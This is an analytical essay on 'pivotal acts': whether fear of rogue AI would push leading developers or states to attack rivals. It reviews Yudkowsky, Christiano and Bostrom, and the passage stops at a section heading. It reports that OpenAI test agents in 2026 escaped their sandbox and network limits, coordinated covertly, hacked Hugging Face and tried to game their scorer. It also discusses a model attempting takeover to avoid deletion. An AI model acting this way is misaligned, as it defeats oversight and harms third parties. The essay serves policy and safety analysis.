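# Pivotal acts and destabilisation: would the need to prevent rogue AI push powerful actors to destabilise the world?

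## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the research in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm on a large scale, concerns how a developer could avoid building a system that permanently escapes human control. A developer that thinks it has succeeded faces a different problem. Suppose a company or government has powerful AI that it believes it can control. It expects others to build equally powerful systems within a year or so, and it doubts that all of them will be as careful. A single failure might kill everyone. The company or government must then decide whether to stop the others, by force if necessary, while it still can.

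Researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a single decisive action, usually taken with the help of advanced AI, that leaves nobody able to build AI that escapes control. Anyone who could perform such an act has a reason to act early, and rivals who see it coming have a reason to act even earlier. Fear of rogue AI could therefore lead powerful actors to sabotage or attack one another even if no AI system ever escaped control.

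### Terms

*Rogue AI* means an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. A program that misbehaves until somebody switches it off is not rogue in this sense, even if it does serious damage. "Loss of control" is a looser phrase, because the loss can be temporary. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel used the phrase in September 2026 for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

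*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and guesses run from days to years.

How much a lead matters depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. A six-month lead may not be a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a developer six months ahead could have superintelligence while its nearest follower is still short of AGI. In a ten-year takeoff, six months is only a twentieth of the total time, so the follower will have most of the leader's capabilities.

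A first strike can be preventive or preemptive. A state makes a *preventive attack* because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later, as when it bombs a half-built reactor. It makes a *preemptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to strike, as when it bombs aircraft while their crews fuel them for a raid. A leader in AI that wrecked a follower's data centres would be acting preventively, but unlike the usual preventive attacker, it would fear the follower's carelessness more than its strength, so a sincere promise of peaceful intentions would do little to reassure it. The follower might strike preventively because it expects the leader to dominate it in a few years, or preemptively because it thinks the leader's sabotage will start tomorrow.

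### The argument in five premises

The case that a need to stop rogue AI would destabilise the world runs as follows.

1. One uncontrolled system anywhere could endanger everyone.
2. The leader has only a short time before others catch up.
3. Measures short of coercion will not stop the others.
4. The coercive measures look like attacks to their targets.
5. Rivals foresee this and may strike first.

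The first premise concerns everyone who can build, steal or download a dangerous system, so the number of builders matters. If ten developers each ran an independent 2 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 per cent. A leader could therefore trust each of its rivals fairly well and still fear the group. The premise is weakest in its use of the word "everyone", because a rogue system would presumably meet resistance, including from people who have well-behaved AI of similar power, and the premise holds only if that resistance fails.

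Premise 2 is about the leader, whether a company or a state, and the few actors close behind it. The leader has less time to act than its full lead, because making its system safe and able to stop others takes up part of that lead. A developer that is nine months ahead and spends six months on this work has three months left. A leader that is years ahead could wait and negotiate, and one with no lead would have nothing to act with, so the pressure to use force is greatest somewhere in between.

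The third premise mainly concerns governments, because they can sign treaties, license developers and restrict chip sales. Companies can also agree to slow down, publish their safety methods, or sell access to their systems so cheaply that rivals have less reason to build their own. If some combination of these measures works well enough, the argument fails at this premise, because preventing rogue AI would not require attacking anyone.

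Premise 4 introduces the target's point of view. If one company disables another company's computers in the same country, it commits a crime that courts can deal with. If the computers are abroad, the target's government has to work out who ordered the operation and what comes next, and it may well not believe that a private firm acted alone. An operation meant only to halt dangerous research could look to the target exactly like the first step in a bid for domination, partly because AI able to halt the research might also be able to carry out such a bid.

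In premise 5, the actors who strike first are mainly states, and those with nuclear weapons matter most. Companies that feared a rival's pivotal act could respond more mildly by speeding up, working in secret or asking their governments for protection, though each of these might leave the leader even less time and make its government more nervous.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it deserves some caution. If each premise has an 80 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is about 33 per cent. But 33 per cent understates the danger in one respect, because the first three premises can cause harm even if they are false, as long as people believe them. Rivals respond to what they think the leader believes, so a frightened rival could attack even if the leader is wrong that a rogue system threatens everyone, or has privately decided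 never to use force.

### What happened in 2026

Two events of 2026 bear on the argument. In the first, in July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing how well an unreleased research model and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws, and had lowered their safeguards for the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200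 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

The second event came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection, and no model had been placed at that level for cybersecurity before. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new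 kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A rogue system with such skills would be harder to contain, which supports premise 1, and a leader with such a system might be able to use it to stop its rivals.

Neither event shows that rogue AI exists. The July agents had goals that OpenAI did not intend, but OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening. Their aims were also small. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, and their efforts did not improve their score. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have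 done something much worse in other circumstances, and premise 1 depends most on the answer to that question.

Human inattention also contributed a good deal. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, and two days later it resumed testing. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and two co-authors argue on such grounds against the word "rogue" itself, because it draws investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from managers' decisions. They have a point about July, but it does not follow that rogue AI is an empty category, since a badly managed company could build a system that good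 management can no longer stop.

The incident also doesn't fit the picture of a careful leader surrounded by careless followers, because the developer whose agents got loose was OpenAI, one of the leaders. Any actor that plans to use its own controlled AI against others' uncontrolled AI has to judge correctly which systems are controlled, including its own. OpenAI reports some progress. In a simulation built from the hardest tasks in the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI ran the simulation itself, and it tested for behaviour the company had just spent weeks trying to remove.

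Astra's Critical label covers attacks on computers and doesn't imply superintelligence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A pivotal act also has to last, and breaking into a rival's network is not enough to end its AI programme, because the rival can restore its files, rebuild and hide better the next time.

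Evidence since September has mostly strengthened the case that AI abilities are growing fast. On 1 December the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had not planted a way into the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median costs of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours. This drop in cost between two versions of one model suggests that such an ability might quickly get cheaper for everyone, which is the assumption in premise 2. In August, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its July agents' abilities. The December test can't confirm that,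 because both successful models were OpenAI's.

The test was also a little easier than the institute intended, because a fault in the network's router gave the models a better starting position. No human defenders were on watch, and the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. In *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

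There have been further lapses of control, but their number is disputed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. One alleged episode bears on the second half of the definition of rogue AI. The complaint says that an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.

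Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe, but it would fall well short of the threat to everyone's survival that would make a pivotal act seem necessary.

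The events of 2026 offer very little evidence on premises 4 and 5. Nobody used AI to coerce a rival developer, so nobody had to decide how to respond. Nguyen and colleagues list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general as the authorities that responded to the July break-in, and these opened inquiries. A smaller episode in November gives a little evidence of how officials might interpret an ambiguous event. After failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports ordinary technical explanations: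 a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

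## What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. At first he called an event pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, whether good or bad. An event could qualify by settling whether humanity wins or loses, drastically changing the odds, or changing the conditions that would later decide the outcome. His first example was an AI with the wrong values taking over the universe.

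This breadth caused trouble when more researchers began using the term. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so how hard a pivotal act is depends heavily on whether destruction counts. In November 2021 another researcher, with Yudkowsky's agreement, edited Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which now limits the term to actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Bad events of that size are called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both. The *Pivotal Acts* page on the AI Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish, still had no definition in June 2026.

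The new wording also drops the clause about changing later conditions. A pivotal act must now settle a win or drastically raise the probability of one, so success is part of the definition. If a government wrecks every rival's computers and thereby starts a war in which somebody builds a rogue system anyway, it has not performed a pivotal act, even if it meant to prevent that outcome. An actor can't be sure beforehand that its act will qualify, because it has only a forecast and an intention. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, mainly criticises the intention.

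### Examples and non-examples

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to be tempted to stretch it and asks them not to. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. Applicants will want to write papers they know they can finish, perhaps on driverless lorries and unemployment. They can then argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each link may be real, but the paper would be one small influence among thousands on relations between countries.

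In his main positive example, an AI can build advanced devices but is barred from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators use it to make a machine that scans human brains, then run copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years of thinking per day. The researchers might still fail to solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, so the act doesn't save the world by itself. It counts as pivotal because the same fifty people would otherwise have to keep pace with everybody else's AI projects, and because nobody else was supplying researchers of this kind.

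In one example, a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, improves itself and turns everything within reach into paperclips. Before November 2021 this was called a pivotal event, and it is now called an existential catastrophe. In another example, driverless cars all malfunction at once and deliberately run people over, but humanity carries on. The disaster might influence later AI development, but under a guarded definition some influence isn't enough to make it pivotal. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, fail to qualify for the same reason.

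Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Dealing continues until an ace comes up or something stops it. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Slowing the dealing by 1 per cent would not be pivotal either. He gives no threshold between these cases, so people can reasonably disagree about an act that raises the chance of a red ace from 40 to 60 per cent.

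Some of Arbital's candidates, such as making people much more intelligent or running researchers at high speed, need not involve force. But preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences restricts what other people can build. In conversation, many researchers use "pivotal act" to mean shutting down all rival projects, and the argument that pivotal acts would destabilise the world applies mainly to acts of that sort.

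### Melting the GPUs

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a fellow AI researcher who was more optimistic about alignment, discussed what such an act would have to achieve. Yudkowsky guessed that, at best, only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would scale it up until it destroyed the world. He concluded that somebody had to use an early AGI to prevent this. His example was to build microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air and melt every graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip most developers use to train AI, but nothing else.

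Yudkowsky used the GPU example to show roughly how much power any pivotal act requires, and was not proposing to carry it out. Machines loose in the open world would run into many complications, and making sure they harmed only chips would be needlessly hard. He had an easier act in mind, but he thinks every sufficient act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as politically acceptable. If he described a real candidate, listeners would accuse him of planning it. With the GPU example, he can answer, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

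In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required for a pivotal act. If it were not an overestimate, it would be the least powerful act that works, and he could no longer disown it. He also uses this example to test AI alignment proposals, asking whether the method would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many proposals fail because the resulting system would be too weak or the method couldn't control a strong one.

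This device leaves outsiders unable to examine the real candidate. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the candidate was easier to align and also outside the Overton window. That gives some support to premise 4, because Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea, expects the real acts to meet roughly the same political resistance as destroying everybody's chips. He has also conceded that he doesn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry one out, since he doesn't expect the owners of the leading developers or their governments to knowingly go along with it.

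### The minimal act

MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. People don't yet know what such a future would look like, so they need a stable period in which to work it out without rushing. The stable period can't start until the end of the acute risk period, during which some actor could still build AI that destroys humanity. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would take a new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was an AGI that carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI therefore wanted a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.

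*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* says that developers should put as much work as they can into safety, not do the minimum of alignment work, as some readers had thought it meant. They should also leave out every capability they can do without, because each one is another thing to align and another way to fail. The system should still fail safely if it turns out much smarter than its developers intended.

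"Minimal" refers to the AI's capabilities and has little to do with how the act affects other countries. Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, which sounds quite peaceful. Yudkowsky replied that this would need a system that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, and he considers both abilities more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. If he is right, the act safest to entrust to an AI could be among the most aggressive towards other people. A developer that followed MIRI's advice might then reduce the risk from its own system by choosing an act more likely to start a war.

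### Why Yudkowsky thinks there are no weak pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop other actors from destroying the world with theirs. People often suggest using a weak AI for some useful task that seems safe, since a system that can't do much can't do much harm. But Yudkowsky assumes that five other actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader becoming able to, and a weak system would not stop them. He compares it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing about the developer six months behind.

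If people could stop all the other builders without AI, he continues, they could do it now. They can't, because the others don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. So the AI has to think of things that people would not have come up with, and any system that can do this is dangerous if its goals are wrong. Its developers can't make it safe through trial and error either. Training usually lets a system fail many times, but nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. MIRI's later edition of *AGI Ruin* mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in this passage but keeps the argument.

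The fact that people haven't performed a pivotal act is weak evidence that they can't. Nuclear powers could already destroy a large share of the world's chip factories. They refrain because doing so would kill enormous numbers of people and probably start a war, and most of them see no reason to do it anyway. Governments can also become willing to do more without any help from AI. If a rogue system killed a million people and then failed, governments might accept inspections, or even attacks, that they would now refuse to consider. Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing in a narrower form, that no act is at once safe, sufficient and acceptable to today's governments.

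In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes the need for dangerous AI. He expects early systems to manage large technical projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, with people involved at first. He also thinks that in almost every field of research, checking a proposal is much easier than producing it, so people could verify an AI's ideas about alignment. This is a good reply where the goal is knowledge, but it helps less against a developer that has access to the knowledge and ignores it.

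### Hard cases

Delaying all dangerous AI by five years doesn't qualify as a pivotal act on its own, because development can resume when the delay ends. The delay could be decisive if researchers need four years to learn how to align superintelligence and developers then use what they learned, but it would achieve very little if researchers need twenty. Whether the delay is pivotal therefore depends on how long the research takes, which nobody knows in advance.

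Even perfectly enforced export controls on advanced chips would not end the acute risk period, because they slow some foreign developers but do not restrict domestic ones. They might give a leading developer valuable extra time for safety work, but the outcome would then depend mostly on how the developer used that time.

A binding treaty could qualify if it lasted and covered everyone able to build rogue AI. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares called for a strong international ban on superintelligence in a 2025 book, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes an agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The research limits matter because, according to *AGI Ruin*, weaker actors will eventually be able to build dangerous AI with less computing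 power, so joint restraint by powerful actors only postpones the danger unless both hardware and software stop improving everywhere. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A treaty is also not clearly an "act", because many people would have to negotiate it and then enforce it for years. Some researchers would rather call that a pivotal process.

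A target can rebuild after a missile strike on its data centres, just as it can after a rival breaks into its network. The strike would therefore only delay the target, perhaps briefly, and might start a war. Destroying the chip factories as well would lengthen the delay, but the attacker would still need a way to use the extra time. So many attacks that states could carry out today would alarm rivals as much as a pivotal act would, without ending the danger.

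The last case is an act that permanently removes all rival projects but buys little time. Suppose a coalition shuts down every other developer and then comes under pressure from its own members to hand control to a far more powerful AI within months. The definition requires only a drastically higher probability of a good outcome, so a pivotal act need not buy ample time, although some researchers insist that it must. If the shutdown raised humanity's chance of survival from 5 to 60 per cent, it would probably qualify, even if the following months were frantic. It would not qualify if haste led the coalition to give the AI goals that made the future worse than the danger it had removed, because a pivotal act must be good overall.

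### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

A pivotal act need not be a takeover. If the fifty fast researchers found a reliable method of alignment and every developer adopted it, they would have ended the danger without ruling anyone. A takeover could even be the opposite of a pivotal act, if a dictator used a decisive strategic advantage to conquer the world and then carelessly built a rogue system.

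The distinction is much less clear for coercive acts. Christiano points out that many of Yudkowsky's examples require a developer to gain overwhelming power and then use it for one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the developer dictate a new world order, and he thinks existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky has similarly said of his own example that machines that could find and melt GPUs anywhere could probably melt other things with little extra work. The only safeguard would be the operator's restraint, which a rival could not check.

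The restraint might not last, even if sincere. Programmers can run AI on chips other than GPUs, so a ban would probably have to widen over time, and whoever enforced it would come to resemble a world government. Defenders of pivotal acts argue that they differ from conquest because a conqueror takes something from others, whereas a pivotal actor prevents everyone's death and can leave other people as much say over the future as they had before. That may fairly describe a sincere actor's motives, but an insincere actor would make the same promise.

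Christiano also considers the route unnecessary. Getting governments to restrict computers would be an unusual political success, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival suggest. He adds that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates both how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond.

### Does the term help?

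Some researchers would drop the term "pivotal act" because they think it creates a false break between a few decisive acts and everything else, and encourages people to look for heroic interventions. They compare AI to a nuclear power plant. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor, but engineers mostly make plants safe by adding layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. AI might become safer in a similar way, through many pressures that could together be decisive even if no single event looked important at the time. For example, if aligned systems also perform better, developers will have commercial reasons to work on alignment.

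Christiano calls the notion misguided for related reasons. He expects aligned AI to reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by showing convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by using up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that would let a rogue system grow explosively. None of these has to be pivotal alone. For example, ten measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would together leave only about 11 per cent of the original, although Yudkowsky would probably dismiss each measure as too small.

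Supporters of a strict definition answer that many plans sound helpful but wouldn't end the acute risk period even if they all succeeded. The arithmetic above assumes that the ten measures work against every developer. If all ten depend on voluntary cooperation, a developer that refuses to cooperate poses as much risk as before. A strict term makes people ask who could still build rogue AI once their plan has worked. One supporter recalls telling people who called a delay of a few years a "pivotal act" that they also needed a plan for using the time, and says this seemed to be news to them.

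The supporters are right to ask that question, and at least one critic of the term accepts it. But it doesn't follow that the answer must be a single act. Whether it must be depends partly on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, defenders would already have AI only slightly weaker than the leader's, and gradual measures would have more opportunities to work.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the phrase "AI defense system" instead. The phrase leaves open how to protect against unaligned AI, but makes clear that somebody has to build an aligned AI capable enough to do so. It is also gentler, perhaps misleadingly so, because such a system might work by disabling other people's computers.

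## Whether stopping rogue AI needs one actor to act for everyone

The world needs a pivotal act only if, without one, somebody will eventually build rogue AI that nobody can stop. People who expect this think that attack will be easier than defence, that more developers will become able to build dangerous systems every year, and that a single failure would be enough to let an unstoppable one loose. Most of their critics accept that the danger is real, but doubt that one actor has to end it for everyone.

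### One failure among many builders

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

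Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because physics students would keep rediscovering the method. Persuasion would also do little. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to use such a weapon might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause a catastrophe, and one might be enough.

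People could build rogue AI without wanting to destroy anything. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be certain. Their leaders would have preferred to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. An AI developer that sees a small risk in its own system and a larger one in its rivals' systems is in much the same position. Ordinary, well-meaning people could therefore cause a disaster too, and there are far more of them than people who want to destroy the world.

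None of this shows that one actor must act for everyone. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, as devastation, and a rogue system could do that much damage and still be defeated. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The only general remedies he finds are very effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He allows that one superpower might become dominant enough to impose a remedy on everybody in an emergency. That would satisfy the hypothesis, but he doesn't judge whether such powers would be good overall.

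His remarks on timing further support the case for necessity. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new danger could leave only hours or days between people seeing it clearly and needing protection in place. Governments could not negotiate a treaty that fast. But an actor that only then began preparing a pivotal act would also be too late, so the argument favours whoever prepared in advance, whether one state or a group.

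### Attack and defence

A single failure to prevent rogue AI would be enough for disaster only if the rogue system won. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks attackers would have the advantage, because setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he suggests that an attacker's AI could hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent until it found a weapon that worked. Herd cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre, who argues that a pivotal act is necessary if the decisive way of fighting favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Tyre considers these assumptions very reasonable because of adverse selection, meaning that attackers can pick whichever method suits them best, including one the defender hasn't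 dealt with.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). As Herd summarises it, Byrnes concentrates on uncontrolled AI that attacks early, mainly by triggering a full nuclear exchange, before society has fully hardened its networks. A system that doesn't care whether people survive has options that most human attackers would reject. However, a nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations and chip factories such a system depends on, so it would need robots to replace them or have to be willing to risk losing them.

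Herd thinks that scenario is less likely than his own, because he expects developers mostly to succeed in making AI follow instructions. He fears that a person will order an obedient AI to take over. Such an AI isn't rogue in the sense used here, but its existence would give a leader a reason to stop other projects even if no developer ever lost control of an AI.

Cybersecurity offers some recent evidence on attack and defence. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of some security fixes before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This gives attackers a cheap advantage, but it lasts only until the update arrives, and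 the browser's makers can shorten the wait. Defenders against a new disease would find the wait much harder to shorten, because vaccinating people takes far longer than updating software.

The first rogue systems might also be too weak to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) suggests that a model expecting its developer to delete or replace it may gamble on a small chance of taking over, since the alternative is certain defeat. It might also overestimate its own strength, or have a much smaller goal than world domination. People would probably survive such an attempt and learn from it. This is a good reason to expect some early warning, but a more patient system could still wait until it was strong, which would make it more dangerous.

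In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says he expects slightly weaker systems to have either transformed human research and development or killed people in less exotic ways before any AI can build microscopic machines that overpower humanity. If the weaker systems prove safe, a rogue system would have to defeat defenders with much better technology than today's. He still thinks an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance.

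Growth in the number of developers can cancel out the benefit of better defences. Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of losing control of a system, and each lost system has a probability *q* of defeating everyone's defences. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The earlier example of ten developers with a 2 per cent risk each, which came to about 18 per cent, assumed no useful defence (*q* = 1). If defenders can stop nine rogue systems in ten, the figure drops to about 2 per cent, but it returns to about 18 per cent if the number of developers grows to a hundred. Real failures would not be fully independent, because developers copy one another's methods and would share some mistakes. But the calculation shows why someone who expects a thousand developers finds good defences less reassuring than someone who expects five.

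### How long a leader has

The number of builders depends on how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests of AI models into one score. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months.

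Competitors with closed models are closer still. In the two weeks from 5 February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models that Epoch scores at 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6. These differences are well within Epoch's margins of error, so by this measure the leader might be a few weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, or not ahead at all. Each company also has unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell from public releases who is leading or by how much.

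Other measures put open models further behind. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open model at cyber tasks, was about as capable as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months where the test data are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. It takes a series of scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to pass each score and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several scores that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. The lag was shortest around then and has grown since.

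Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But private tests may exaggerate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose setups sometimes make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models reach high scores early.

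Even if a leader knew the lag exactly, it would not know how much time it has. All these figures compare today's open models with older closed ones, whereas a leader needs to know when others will match its current system. The measured lag can differ a lot from the time others will take to catch up. Epoch puts the lag at only four months, yet it compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One likely reason is that the best closed score rises in jumps, so an open model can match the score from just before a jump and still have most of that jump to make up.

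Benchmarks also don't measure the ability that matters most here, an AI's ability to escape control and defeat whoever tries to stop it. A follower could steal a system with that ability, which would cut the lag to zero. Or the follower might have such a system but lack the computers to run many copies, which would give the leader more time. The leader's own safety work would also use up part of any lead.

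Over several years, the amount of computing power needed for training probably matters more than the lag. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that were most efficient for their date, and counts gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after its first long run on large amounts of data. A follower with 1 per cent of the leader's computing power would need a little over four years to train a system that the leader can train today if the requirement falls threefold a year, about 20 months if it falls 16-fold, and less than 14 months if it falls 60-fold.

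These rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If followers get some of that data from the leader's published models, a leader that kept its best system secret might stay ahead for longer. On any of these estimates, the number of possible builders still grows.

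The value of a lead also depends on how quickly AI capabilities grow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI that has automated AI research improves its own software, which makes it better at research, without needing new chips. Extremely dangerous abilities could then emerge suddenly, and a four-month lead might be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab, argues that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test, so researchers could not have made them in small experiments and then scaled them up. If that remains true, it would be harder for a leader to pull far ahead, or for a small follower to overtake it with a single idea.

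### Reducing the danger gradually

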